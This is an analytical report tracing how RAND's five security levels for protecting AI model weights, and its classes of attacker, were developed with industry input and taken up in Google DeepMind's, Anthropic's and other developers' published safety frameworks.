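# How RAND's Security Levels Reached AI Developers: Industry Bodies, Think Tanks, People and Conferences

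## RAND's five security levels and how to tell whether a developer borrowed them

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rate how well an AI developer protects its model weights against theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) set out the scale for RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, and several developers have since used it in their published safety policies. How the scale reached them is less clear. A security team can read a report, hear about it at a meeting, or hire someone who worked on it. It can also rank attackers and protections independently and produce a scale that looks much the same.

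A developer may borrow only RAND's idea of ranking attackers by strength, only the labels SL1 to SL5, or only the security measures that RAND lists for each level. A policy may therefore contain RAND's measures without its labels, or use the labels for quite different measures.

### Why developers guard model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. Two of the RAND authors, Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, say in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that there are sometimes trillions of them. Training a model costs far more than using it. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent for a finished model to process a thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.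 The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. While the weights are on its own servers, a developer can monitor what users ask for and cut them off. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo explained that a thief avoids these controls by running the model independently, and can remove its trained refusals with some further training. Governments are partly worried about rivals. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage.

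Developers take the risk of weight theft seriously. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Jason Clinton, speaking as Anthropic's chief information security officer, said he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, though Meta's Llama weights leaked onto the internet in March 2023. There is also disagreement about how much keeping weights secret reduces risk. VentureBeat quotes a Stanford policy brief that found little evidence so far that openly available weights add risk beyond existing technology. RAND's report leaves open which models deserve protection, and how much. Its scale is for people who have already decided that a given model is worth securing against a given attacker.

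Developers set out how they will make that decision in a frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safety and security measures. For example, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the developer may have to tighten security before it trains or releases a stronger model. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. Both predate RAND's final report, which cites them. RAND (2024) observed that such policies often defined their levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. It offered its own levels as a rough blueprint for those plans.

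### Five classes of attack and five levels of defence

Nevo and colleagues sort attacking operations into five classes by operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and define each of RAND's security levels as the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Class of operation | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | A system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | SL1: can likely thwart them |
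| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; insiders have access but far fewer resources | SL3: can likely thwart them |
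| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of them |

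The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations behind them. A capable criminal group that launches a standard attack indiscriminately across the internet is running an OC1 or OC2 operation, even if it is capable of more. The most capable states can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. The class names are only examples, and where a name conflicts with the numbers listed under it, the numbers take precedence. The classes are also cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can.

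OC3 unusually combines two different kinds of attacker. One is a gang of ten outside professionals, and the other is a single disgruntled employee who has little money and no attack infrastructure but may already be able to reach the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. An example from Nevo's interview with Rodriguez and Harris shows why insiders rank so high. If a company gives fifty people full access to the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each won't leak them, the chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third.

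The wording of the levels weakens towards the top. A system at SL1 or SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers, and one at SL2 or SL4 can likely thwart "most" of them. At SL5, the claim that the system can thwart most of its attackers only has to be plausible.

### How a measure gets its level

RAND links attackers to defences through a list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways of getting at the weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins. It asked experts, including staff of AI developers, how feasible each vector was for each class of operation, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, each further step adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means a chance above 80 per cent. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences, plus any specific defence that the attack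 is meant to beat. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if it doesn't deliver them by itself.

A measure against an attack belongs in the lowest security level whose matching class scores above 1 for that attack.

One example is side-channel attacks, which read a computer's secrets from physical traces such as its power consumption or the signals it gives off. (Security specialists call protection against leaked signals TEMPEST, an American code name.) Nevo and colleagues score these attacks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5. The score first rises above 1 at OC4, so protection should first appear at SL4. The SL4 list does include weight storage that resists the simplest TEMPEST attacks, and SL5 adds stronger measures such as injected noise and random-looking delays. Bribery scores 1, 1, 4, 4 and 5. Its score jumps at OC3, and a programme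 against insider threats first appears at SL3.

The rule does not explain every placement. Eavesdropping and wiretaps score above 1 only from OC3 upwards, yet RAND already requires encryption of weights in transit at SL2, presumably because encryption is inexpensive and also guards against other threats. Some measures do not correspond to any single attack. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, based on a judgement about redundancy rather than a score. It describes the final placement as the product of repeated consultation with experts, not of a strict formula. Shared judgement calls are therefore better evidence of borrowing than placements that follow from well-known facts about attackers, which another team of competent engineers could more easily reach independently.

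### The definition of a level and its benchmark measures

By definition, SL3 is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. The definition mentions no device and no procedure. Separately, RAND gives each level a benchmark, a list of concrete measures that it estimates to be the minimum for a system meeting the level's goal. The lists are cumulative, and a few entries show how they climb:

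- SL1 includes multifactor authentication and weight encryption on a best-effort basis.
- SL2 moves the weights off employees' own devices and onto servers.
- SL3 lets authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard.
- SL4 uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave the weight store.
- SL5 keeps the weights, except in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world.

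A developer could meet the definition of SL3 with measures that are not on RAND's list. It could also implement nearly everything on the list and still not meet the definition, because a thief needs only one forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights. When RAND defined SL5, the highest level, in 2024, it stated that nobody could yet achieve it, partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

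The experts also disagreed about the lists, more so at higher levels. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

Nevo and colleagues write that the levels are "not meant to be used as a standard", and the chapter that defines them describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". The benchmarks are meant to inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a short notice from the security firm that Lahav heads, likewise calls the benchmark systems "preliminary" and says they only "roughly achieve" each level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), however, builds a standard around the top level and lists RAND's report first in its references. So when a company promises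 "SL3", the label alone doesn't show whether it is promising an outcome against a class of attacker or a set of measures.

### Evidence of borrowing

Four kinds of evidence can help show whether a developer borrowed from RAND: an explicit citation, an unusual detail copied from RAND's work, the order of events, and a documented link through a person or meeting.

A citation is the plainest evidence of borrowing. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), introduces its information security measures as "based on recommendations in RAND's" report. But the quoted passage contains no SL number and describes attackers only as non-state and "eventually state-level", so it shows that the developer borrowed RAND's measures, but not that it borrowed the five-level scale. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)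 refers readers to the RAND report for a detailed overview of weight security, which shows little more than familiarity with the report by April 2025.

In either case, the citation doesn't show the channel, meaning how RAND's terms reached the developer. An engineer who found the report through a search engine would cite it in the same way as one who helped to write it. A developer may also have finished its policy before anyone there opened the report, then added the citation as a courtesy. A developer that doesn't cite RAND may still have borrowed from it, since companies don't have to credit the sources of their security policies.

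If a developer doesn't cite RAND, distinctive wording and numbering can be evidence that it borrowed the levels. Ranking attackers by capability is not, because RAND itself calls some notion of increasingly capable attackers "necessary" for matching security to a model's capabilities, and a developer doing that would probably come up with one independently. The letters SL are also weak evidence, because ISA/IEC 62443, an established series of security standards for industrial control systems that RAND mentions, has numbered security levels too.

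Details that RAND could easily have chosen differently are better evidence of borrowing. Its attacker budgets rise from one class to the next by a factor of ten, then a hundred, then ten, then a hundred. Its layers of security double from two to four to eight. It also puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some developers as committed to securing weights against "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", which is RAND's exact title for OC3. Shared errors and inconsistencies are better evidence still, because two writers are unlikely to produce the same one independently. RAND's report puts the number of attacks that only states can carry out at "about a dozen" in its summary and eight in its main text, while its table of scores contains nine. Anyone who repeats the eight has very likely read the text and not counted the table.

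Matching lists of measures need more care, because RAND drew its benchmarks partly from public standards. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, and SL4 includes the "High" requirements of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services. A developer that names either may have taken it directly from the government rather than from RAND. A match at SL4 or SL5 is stronger evidence of borrowing than one at SL1, where nearly all the experts agree. A match also doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because RAND consulted people from the developers, and a shared phrase may have started with a developer and ended up in the report.

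Dates can sometimes show who borrowed from whom. RAND published an interim report in 2023, and VentureBeat was covering it as new research by December of that year. The final report came out in May 2024, and RAND announced it in a newsletter of 30 May, *One Way to Make AI More Secure* (2024). Coverage of the interim report gives 40 attack vectors, while the final report has 38, so the number in a later document is a clue to which version its writer had seen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 July 2026, extended the scheme from weights to the know-how behind AI models. It gave that know-how its own levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and renamed the 2024 scale WSL1 to WSL5. A policy that uses "WSL3" was almost certainly written after that paper, or at least after its drafts.

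Publication dates can rule out borrowing if a framework came out long enough before RAND's report, but they cannot prove it, since a later framework may have been written independently. The gap has to be long because RAND's scale was circulating before the final report. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) gave a few highlights from a working version of the "soon-to-be-released" report, including that it proposed five security levels and what the fifth would demand. A framework published a few months before the final report could therefore still have drawn on a draft. RAND may also have borrowed from developers. The 2023 frameworks came before the final report, and RAND wrote that its levels "align with existing voluntary policies", so Anthropic's 2023 policy and RAND's 2024 scale may resemble each other partly because RAND drew on the policy.

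The last kind of evidence is a name or an event, such as an employee in the acknowledgements, a researcher who changed jobs, or a workshop with a known date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues record that they sought comments on their draft from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's safety and security body. This documents contact between RAND and people around the developers, but not what those people learned from it. RAND was also the one asking for comments, and it asked after the original labels were already in circulation. Contact of this kind shows that the scale could have reached a developer this way, but other evidence is needed to show that it did.

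It is usually harder to establish how a developer learned of RAND's work than whether it did. Anyone could read the report on RAND's website from 30 May 2024, so for any framework written after that date, the simplest explanation, that somebody on the security team read it, is usually sufficient. Crediting a particular person, meeting or membership body requires evidence that the public report cannot explain, such as RAND's labels in a developer's document from before May 2024, wording found only in a draft, or a participant's own account of where the idea came from.

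## AI developers' staff as contributors to the RAND report

The earliest channel between RAND and AI developers was the interviews RAND conducted for its report. RAND based its security levels largely on these interviews, and many of the people it interviewed worked for the companies whose security it was describing. Developers could therefore influence the levels as well as be influenced by them.

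RAND sorts its 32 interviewees into six groups. Here, a frontier AI company is one whose models match or exceed the most advanced of their time.

| Group | Interviewees | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 | 25% |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 | 19% |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 | 12.5% |
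| Government national security personnel specialising in information security | 6 | 19% |
| Prominent experts from the information security industry | 6 | 19% |
| Insider threat experts | 2 | 6% |

Fourteen of the 32 interviewees (44 per cent) worked at a frontier AI company at the time, and another four had done so earlier, bringing the total to 18 (56 per cent). RAND doesn't say how many companies the fourteen came from. It calls the interviews a primary source, particularly for its benchmark measures and recommendations, but doesn't record which group suggested what, so the number of company staff interviewed is a poor measure of their influence.

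### What RAND asked the experts to do

An appendix to the report lists the first-round interview questions. Interviewers asked how attackers might get at the weights, and which of those routes AI developers underrated. They then asked which security measures developers should put first, and what the expert would "most advocate for" after considering drawbacks such as lost productivity. The list includes no question about the defences of the interviewees' own employers. But a security chief answering what AI companies should do first will presumably draw on what their own company does, or has tried and failed to do.

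The interviewers asked which measures matter only against stronger attackers, giving insiders and states as examples. They therefore already had some notion of matching defences to the attacker's strength before the developers answered.

The interviewers also asked the experts what would make the report more useful to them, whether they would review drafts, and who else to talk to. If the interviewers followed up the experts' suggestions, word of the project would have spread among security staff who knew one another, and the sample would have leaned towards that circle.

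The experts saw the scale itself in the follow-up rounds, when RAND asked them to correct its five operational capacity classes, list of attacks, table of feasibility scores and successive versions of the benchmarks. They could propose adding or removing a measure, moving it to another level or defining it differently. A security chief who reviewed all of this material would have known the structure of the final report well before the public did, but it is unknown how many of the fourteen company employees did so. The procedure was informal, and the interviewers chose their questions to suit each person's expertise.

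RAND combined the experts' first estimates into tentative scores, sent these back for comment, and then held in-person workshops where the experts could argue with each other. Most experts commented on only a minority of the 38 attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published scores are therefore RAND's judgement of where expert opinion centred, rather than strict averages. Experts who did not comment on a score may have agreed with it or had no view, so some scores may rest on the opinions of a handful of people.

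RAND also made the final judgments. If an expert called an attack infeasible for some class of attacker, but such attackers had already done it in documented cases, RAND set the expert's claim aside.

Expert opinion probably mattered most for attacks specific to AI. RAND normally listed an attack only if it had evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It made an exception when most of the experts who commented thought an attack was emerging and likely, and it listed several AI-specific attacks on that basis. People who had worked inside AI companies were presumably best placed to comment on those.

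RAND looked for compromises where feedback on the benchmarks conflicted. Some of the resulting detail depends on knowing how AI researchers work. At SL3, for example, staff may use the weights only through restricted interfaces, and RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) breaks this rule because it gives full access to the weights. Developers' staff could easily have pointed this out, but the authors may already have known it, since Nevo had worked on machine learning for flood forecasting.

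### When the consultation took place

RAND gives no dates for the interviews, but the consultation most likely ran from about spring 2023 to spring 2024. The best evidence comes from Nevo, who told Rodriguez and Harris in August 2024 that the team had worked on the report for more than a year and had held multiple interviews and workshops. The report was published in May 2024, so the work began in spring 2023 or earlier. The 2023 interim report already listed some 40 attacks, so part of the consultation had probably happened by then.

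Anthropic and OpenAI both published their first frameworks during that window, which makes it hard to tell who influenced whom. Something a developer's employee learned from RAND's team in June 2023 could have fed into a policy published that September, and the same employee could have described the finished policy to RAND in an interview that November.

### The named contributors

RAND thanks 18 experts by name for contributing to the ideas in the report, along with others who preferred to stay anonymous. It added these acknowledgements in a June 2024 revision. The list doesn't include employers or distinguish interviewees from people who helped in other ways. At least 14 interviewees are not on the list, so a developer may have taken part even if none of its staff are named.

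The clearest case is Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief. When VentureBeat covered the interim report in December 2023, Clinton had been in the job for nine months, after 11 years at Google. Clinton therefore joined Anthropic in about March 2023, near the likely start of RAND's work, and very probably contributed while in charge of the security that the levels describe. The article doesn't say what Clinton told RAND, or when.

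Vijay Bolina is the only person named in both RAND's acknowledgements and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the first version of Google DeepMind's policy. The framework names 41 people: eight who developed it, seven who led the work and 26 contributors, including Bolina.

The framework compares its own security levels with RAND's, so at least one person, Bolina, contributed both to RAND's report and to a policy that uses RAND's scale. Bolina may have brought the scale into the framework, but Google gives no job title for Bolina and doesn't say who wrote the security section. The framework also cites RAND's interim report, which any of the other 40 contributors could have read, so the comparison can be explained without Bolina's involvement.

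Phil Venables, Chris Rohlf, Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung and Paul Christiano are also among RAND's 18, but they can't be counted towards any particular company from their names alone. A person's best-known job is a poor guide to their affiliation, because under RAND's grouping somebody who left a developer during the project would go from company staff to independent expert.

### Familiarity, a stake and the direction of influence

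Contributing to the report doesn't amount to endorsing it. RAND warns that not all of the experts support all of its conclusions, and that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of the organisations they belong to. Clinton's name in the acknowledgements doesn't commit Anthropic to RAND's idea of SL3, or even show that Clinton agreed with it. The 32 people disagreed strongly about the higher levels, so the report must contradict some contributors' views.

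The consultation does support the weaker claim that some senior people at AI developers knew and had discussed RAND's terms before the report was published. It may also have given them a stake in the result. A security chief who has debated which level a measure belongs in can explain the scale to colleagues and probably has some reason to prefer it to a rival scale, though this is a guess about motives.

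The same contact makes it harder to tell whether a developer borrowed a measure from RAND or arrived at it independently. For example, one of RAND's SL3 measures requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. If a developer's framework, published in 2025, contained the same rule, the developer may have copied it from the report. Its security chief may instead have seen the rule in a draft in 2023 and introduced it then. Or the company may have had the rule for years, and the chief may have recommended it to RAND. The two documents and their publication dates would be the same in the first and last cases, although in the last case RAND borrowed the rule from the developer.

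This affects the benchmark measures most, because RAND relied on the interviews especially for those. A shared measure is weaker evidence of borrowing than it would be if RAND had written its lists alone.

The labels and the numbers behind them are more likely to be RAND's own than the measures listed under each level. RAND consulted experts on its operational capacity classes, so an outsider may have suggested a budget or a team size. But RAND gave the experts a draft to correct, so it probably devised the scheme itself.

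### Later rounds of consultation

After 2024, RAND more clearly influenced the people it interviewed, because it now brought a finished scale to its interviews. For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study of how the US government could strengthen developers' security, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community between January and March 2025. They used RAND's security levels, and the measures listed for them, as the reference point. The interviews covered, among other topics, which measures AI companies found particularly hard to put in place and where government help would do most good. To answer, a company's security staff had to compare their own defences with RAND's list, whether or not they had used it before. Mitch and colleagues don't say how many of the 17 came from AI developers.

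RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic know-how repeated much of the original procedure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 experts for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten attending in person and ten contributing remotely. Two weeks beforehand, participants received worksheets introducing the key definitions, with attacks and countermeasures to rate. The team compared attackers' capabilities with the protection each level would provide, and adjusted levels that seemed too weak or too strong. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

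The resulting report lists participants' expertise but not their names or employers. Four were in security leadership, four in security engineering and one each in AI research and AI safety, among others. The report also describes the worries of security practitioners at frontier AI companies, so some participants probably worked at one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held the workshop under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A developer's employee could therefore have brought RAND's terms back to their company, or contributed a suggestion to RAND's draft, without any public record of it.

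## What the developers' published frameworks take from RAND

RAND showed its scale to some developers' staff during its consultation, before the public saw it, but few developers used it in their published frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve developers that had published one by December 2025. Three of the twelve (Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Magic) are known to name RAND when they describe how they protect model weights. Only Google DeepMind and Anthropic are known to use RAND's numbered levels, and Anthropic uses only SL4.

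### Google's own levels, with RAND's alongside

Google published the first version of the framework for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, on 17 May 2024, thirteen days before RAND announced its final report. The framework centred on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), capability thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. It defined its own five security levels for model weights, numbered 0 to 4, and gave approximate RAND equivalents for four of them.

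| Google's level | What it involves | RAND equivalent, by Google's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Standard industry controls, such as multifactor authentication and basic access control | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Limited access to the raw weights of the most valuable models, locked-down storage, development models kept apart from production models | L3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need | L3 to L4 |
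| 3: High-trust developer environments | Staff reach models only from hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with enhanced logging | L4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally cannot reach the weights at all, even jointly; specialised hardware protects them | L5 |

Text copied from the PDF shows level 1 as "RAND L3.5", but the 5 is the number of a footnote citing RAND's interim report.

Google probably built its scale separately and added the RAND equivalents afterwards. Its levels mostly describe who inside the company can reach the weights, and by what means, whereas RAND's describe which attackers should fail. Google mentions attackers of a particular strength only at level 4, where it wants to make things difficult "even for well-funded adversaries". Two of Google's levels overlap with RAND's third and two with its fourth, while RAND's first and second have no counterpart. Someone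 adapting RAND's scale would more likely have kept the same divisions between levels. Some of the content is also Google's own, such as the use of TPUs, the AI chips it designs, at level 4.

The equivalences are loose. For level 1, Google lists locked-down storage, records of where each model came from and hardened machine-learning platforms. It doesn't list an insider-threat programme, which RAND's final report places at SL3, the supposed equivalent of level 1.

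Google also listed matching CCLs to security levels as future work, so as of May 2024 it had not decided how much security each dangerous capability calls for. It had borrowed RAND's labels only to show how its own security levels corresponded to RAND's.

### Google adopts RAND's scale

In version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, Google dropped its own security levels and used RAND's to state how much security it recommended for each CCL. It now cited the final report and pointed readers to two pages of it. In a footnote, Google said it meant RAND's security principles "rather than the benchmarks (i.e. concrete measures)", and quoted RAND's warning against treating the benchmarks as a standard. Google said it left the measures out because AI security is an active area of research, so it expected the measures needed for each level to change substantially.

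Google has kept to this arrangement since, with changes to the CCLs and, in 2026, to one of the levels.

| Capability that triggers the level | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks | SL2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | 2 | 2+ |
| Much cheaper or fully automated cyberattacks on weakly defended organisations | SL2 | No separate CCL | No separate CCL |
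| Large-scale harmful manipulation | No CCL | 2 | 2+ |
| Substantial acceleration of AI development | SL3 | 3 | 3 |
| Full automation of AI research and development | SL4 | 4 | 4 |

These assignments are Google's own judgement, not RAND's. In version 2.0, Google reasoned that the people a model would help most with CBRN attacks have few resources and probably couldn't steal it. For cyberattacks, it argued that defences may improve as models do, so the net harm from a theft is unclear and doesn't justify security that slows innovation. It recommended higher security for models that speed up AI research, because a thief could use one to build a stronger model. It accepted "substantial innovation costs" at SL4, but stressed that the whole field would have to adopt that level.

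SL2 looks undemanding beside the 2024 mapping, which put the first step above standard industry practice at roughly RAND's L3. If that mapping was right, in February 2025 Google was recommending little more than standard practice for three of its five misuse thresholds. Google added that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum.

The change of scale made Google's framework easier to compare with other developers' but harder to check. A reader of version 1.0 could ask whether staff at level 3 worked from tamper-resistant workstations. Version 2.0 refers to "security controls and detections at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" but does not list them. The levels are recommendations to the industry rather than firm promises, and Google wrote that whether it adopts the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

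### Google's later versions and "Security Level 2+"

In version 3.0 of its framework, published on 22 September 2025, Google wrote "security level 2" instead of "RAND SL 2". It explained in a footnote that its level N is generally aligned with RAND's SL N, but a reader who misses the footnote could think Google invented the levels. Google also used RAND's classes of attacker, arguing that actors with low to medium resources are unlikely to threaten the weights "at the level of RAND OC3 groups". OC3 is RAND's class for crime syndicates and insiders.

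Version 3.0 also brought back some measures, in short footnotes that list what a level "may include". Level 2 has general measures such as physical security, secure model storage and vulnerability management. Level 3 adds measures to prevent unilateral access, harden infrastructure and stop data leaving. Level 4 adds isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. Preventing unilateral access was the defining feature of level 2 on Google's own 2024 scale, a level Google had equated with RAND's L3 to L4. At least some of the measures Google now lists under RAND's level numbers therefore come from its earlier scale.

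Google also gave a reason for using RAND's levels for models that can speed up AI research. It acknowledged that RAND had not designed them for that case, but wrote that it used them "because it is the most useful reference in this area". This is the closest any of the frameworks comes to explaining why a developer chose RAND's levels. It is consistent with a team looking for a published scale and finding one good candidate, but it doesn't rule out that someone had recommended the report.

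The latest version, 3.1, came out on 17 April 2026, and Google DeepMind's own list of versions still ended there in July. In it Google introduced "Security Level 2+", which takes RAND's SL2 as a baseline and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Its examples include:

- dedicated insider-risk teams, with background checks for staff who have sensitive access
- review of training data for signs of tampering
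- test attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at any hour

RAND has no such level. It assigns insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL3, so Google has added defences against SL3's attackers without claiming to meet SL3. Google also kept its argument that the people helped most by a model with dangerous CBRN capabilities are unlikely to pose a threat at OC3 level, which fits a little awkwardly with the new measures. A staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed the change in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, on the grounds that insider threats are increasingly recognised as a serious risk for AI companies.

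In 2024 Google used RAND's levels to explain its own scale, but by 2026 it was stating its own requirements as amendments to RAND's, as in "2+". The new level makes developers harder to compare, because one at Google's 2+ may have stronger insider controls than one that claims only SL2, and nobody outside Google has defined the difference.

Under version 3.1, as under 3.0, Google may go ahead with a model that reaches a CCL even if it hasn't applied the recommended security level, if Google judges its security adequate on other grounds, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models. Google also sets no RAND level for its new Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant but less than severe harm.

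### Anthropic cites the report first and uses a level later

Anthropic took longer to use RAND's numbers. It already had its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on US biosafety levels in its 2023 policy, so the resemblance between "ASL-3" and "SL3" is not evidence of borrowing.

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and names RAND's report by title. The reference comes late in the requirements for the ASL-3 Security Standard, in a list of existing guidance that Anthropic will align with "where appropriate". The list also includes advice from American and allied security agencies and general standards such as ISO 42001 and NIST 800-53. Anthropic does not use an SL number.

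The link behind that title carries a tracking tag that marks it as coming from a RAND thread on Twitter. The tag includes a number that, read as a standard computer timestamp, falls late on 29 May 2024, just before RAND's newsletter announced the report. Whoever supplied the link had evidently opened RAND's public post or received the link from someone who had. This doesn't mean that Anthropic learned of RAND's work through Twitter. Its security chief, Jason Clinton, very probably contributed to the report. Anthropic's 2023 policy had also promised a fuller list of its security measures once the report was out, according to a comment quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But even where a personal connection exists, a citation may not have come through it.

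Like RAND, Anthropic defines its ASL-3 level by attackers, but it describes them in its own words. The level covers hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It leaves out state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop novel attacks. This puts the boundary close to the one between RAND's OC3 and OC4, though Anthropic gives no budgets or team sizes. RAND classes operations only by how capable they are, whereas Anthropic also considers how much more dangerous its model would make an attacker. It excludes the strongest attackers because it expects further testing to confirm that the difference would be small.

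Anthropic's definition of its ASL-2 Security Standard is closer to RAND's wording. Anthropic describes a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", and RAND's SL2 is a system that can likely thwart most "professional opportunistic efforts". Two teams are less likely to arrive independently at the whole phrase than at the word "opportunistic" alone. It's unclear from the dates who used the phrase first, since Anthropic wrote its first policy during RAND's consultation.

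The overlap with SL3 shrank in May 2025. Anthropic's policy had at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but version 2.2 also excluded sophisticated insiders not working for one (Anthropic, 2026). RAND makes no such exception within OC3.

Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published non-binding descriptions of 17 security controls it planned for ASL-3. Three resemble measures that RAND lists at SL3: research tools that give staff no direct access to weights, a structured insider-threat programme, and mandatory code review, with approval from more than one person for access to weights. Other controls, such as decoy files disguised as model weights, are harder to tie to any one source. Anthropic doesn't credit RAND for any of the 17. Clinton probably took part in the consultation, so Anthropic could have taken the three shared measures from RAND, or RAND from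 Anthropic.

Anthropic also described its next security standard, ASL-4, in terms of attackers. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes ASL-4 security as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" and makes it the minimum for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. This is roughly what RAND means by SL4, but the policy doesn't make that comparison.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February 2026, appears to be the first to include a RAND level number. Anthropic wrote that two capabilities would likely call for security "roughly in line with RAND SL4": substantial help in making novel chemical or biological weapons, and the automation of research in fields such as AI itself. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, keeps this wording for both capabilities.

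Both references appear in a column of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic lists its own plans in a separate column and says that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. For novel weapons, it plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures. For automated research, it plans ambitious security research projects and comprehensive logging of its own AI development. Anthropic therefore uses the term SL4 without committing to meet that level. Google similarly insists that the whole field must adopt SL4.

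Anthropic also uses the label loosely. For automated research, it wants developers to show that theft, even by teams backed by "top-tier states", wouldn't make catastrophic harm much more likely. Under RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most standard operations by leading states, but stopping their top-priority operations takes SL5. Anthropic partly addresses this difference by saying that the requirement depends on which attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. Neither Anthropic nor Google recommends SL5 for any capability. Google equated RAND's L5 with its own top level in 2024, but when it later adopted RAND's scale, it recommended nothing above SL4.

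### The other ten developers

The remaining ten developers say less about attackers, and most don't mention RAND where they discuss weight security. Their rows in the table below are based on the passages METR quoted in December 2025.

| Developer | Names RAND | Uses RAND's level numbers | Describes attackers in its own words | First use of RAND's name or labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Partly, alongside RAND's OC3 | May 2024 ("L3" to "L5"); February 2025 ("SL 2" to "SL 4") |
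| Anthropic | Yes | SL4 only | Yes, in detail | October 2024 (report cited); February 2026 (SL4) |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes: non-state, "eventually" state-level | By 2025 |
| Microsoft | No | No | Yes: "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" | None found |
| G42 | No | No, has its own levels 1 to 4 | Yes: criminals, terrorists, state-backed groups | None found |
| xAI | No | No | Yes: "a motivated non-state actor" | None found |
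| OpenAI | No | No | No | None found |
| Meta | No | No | No | None found |
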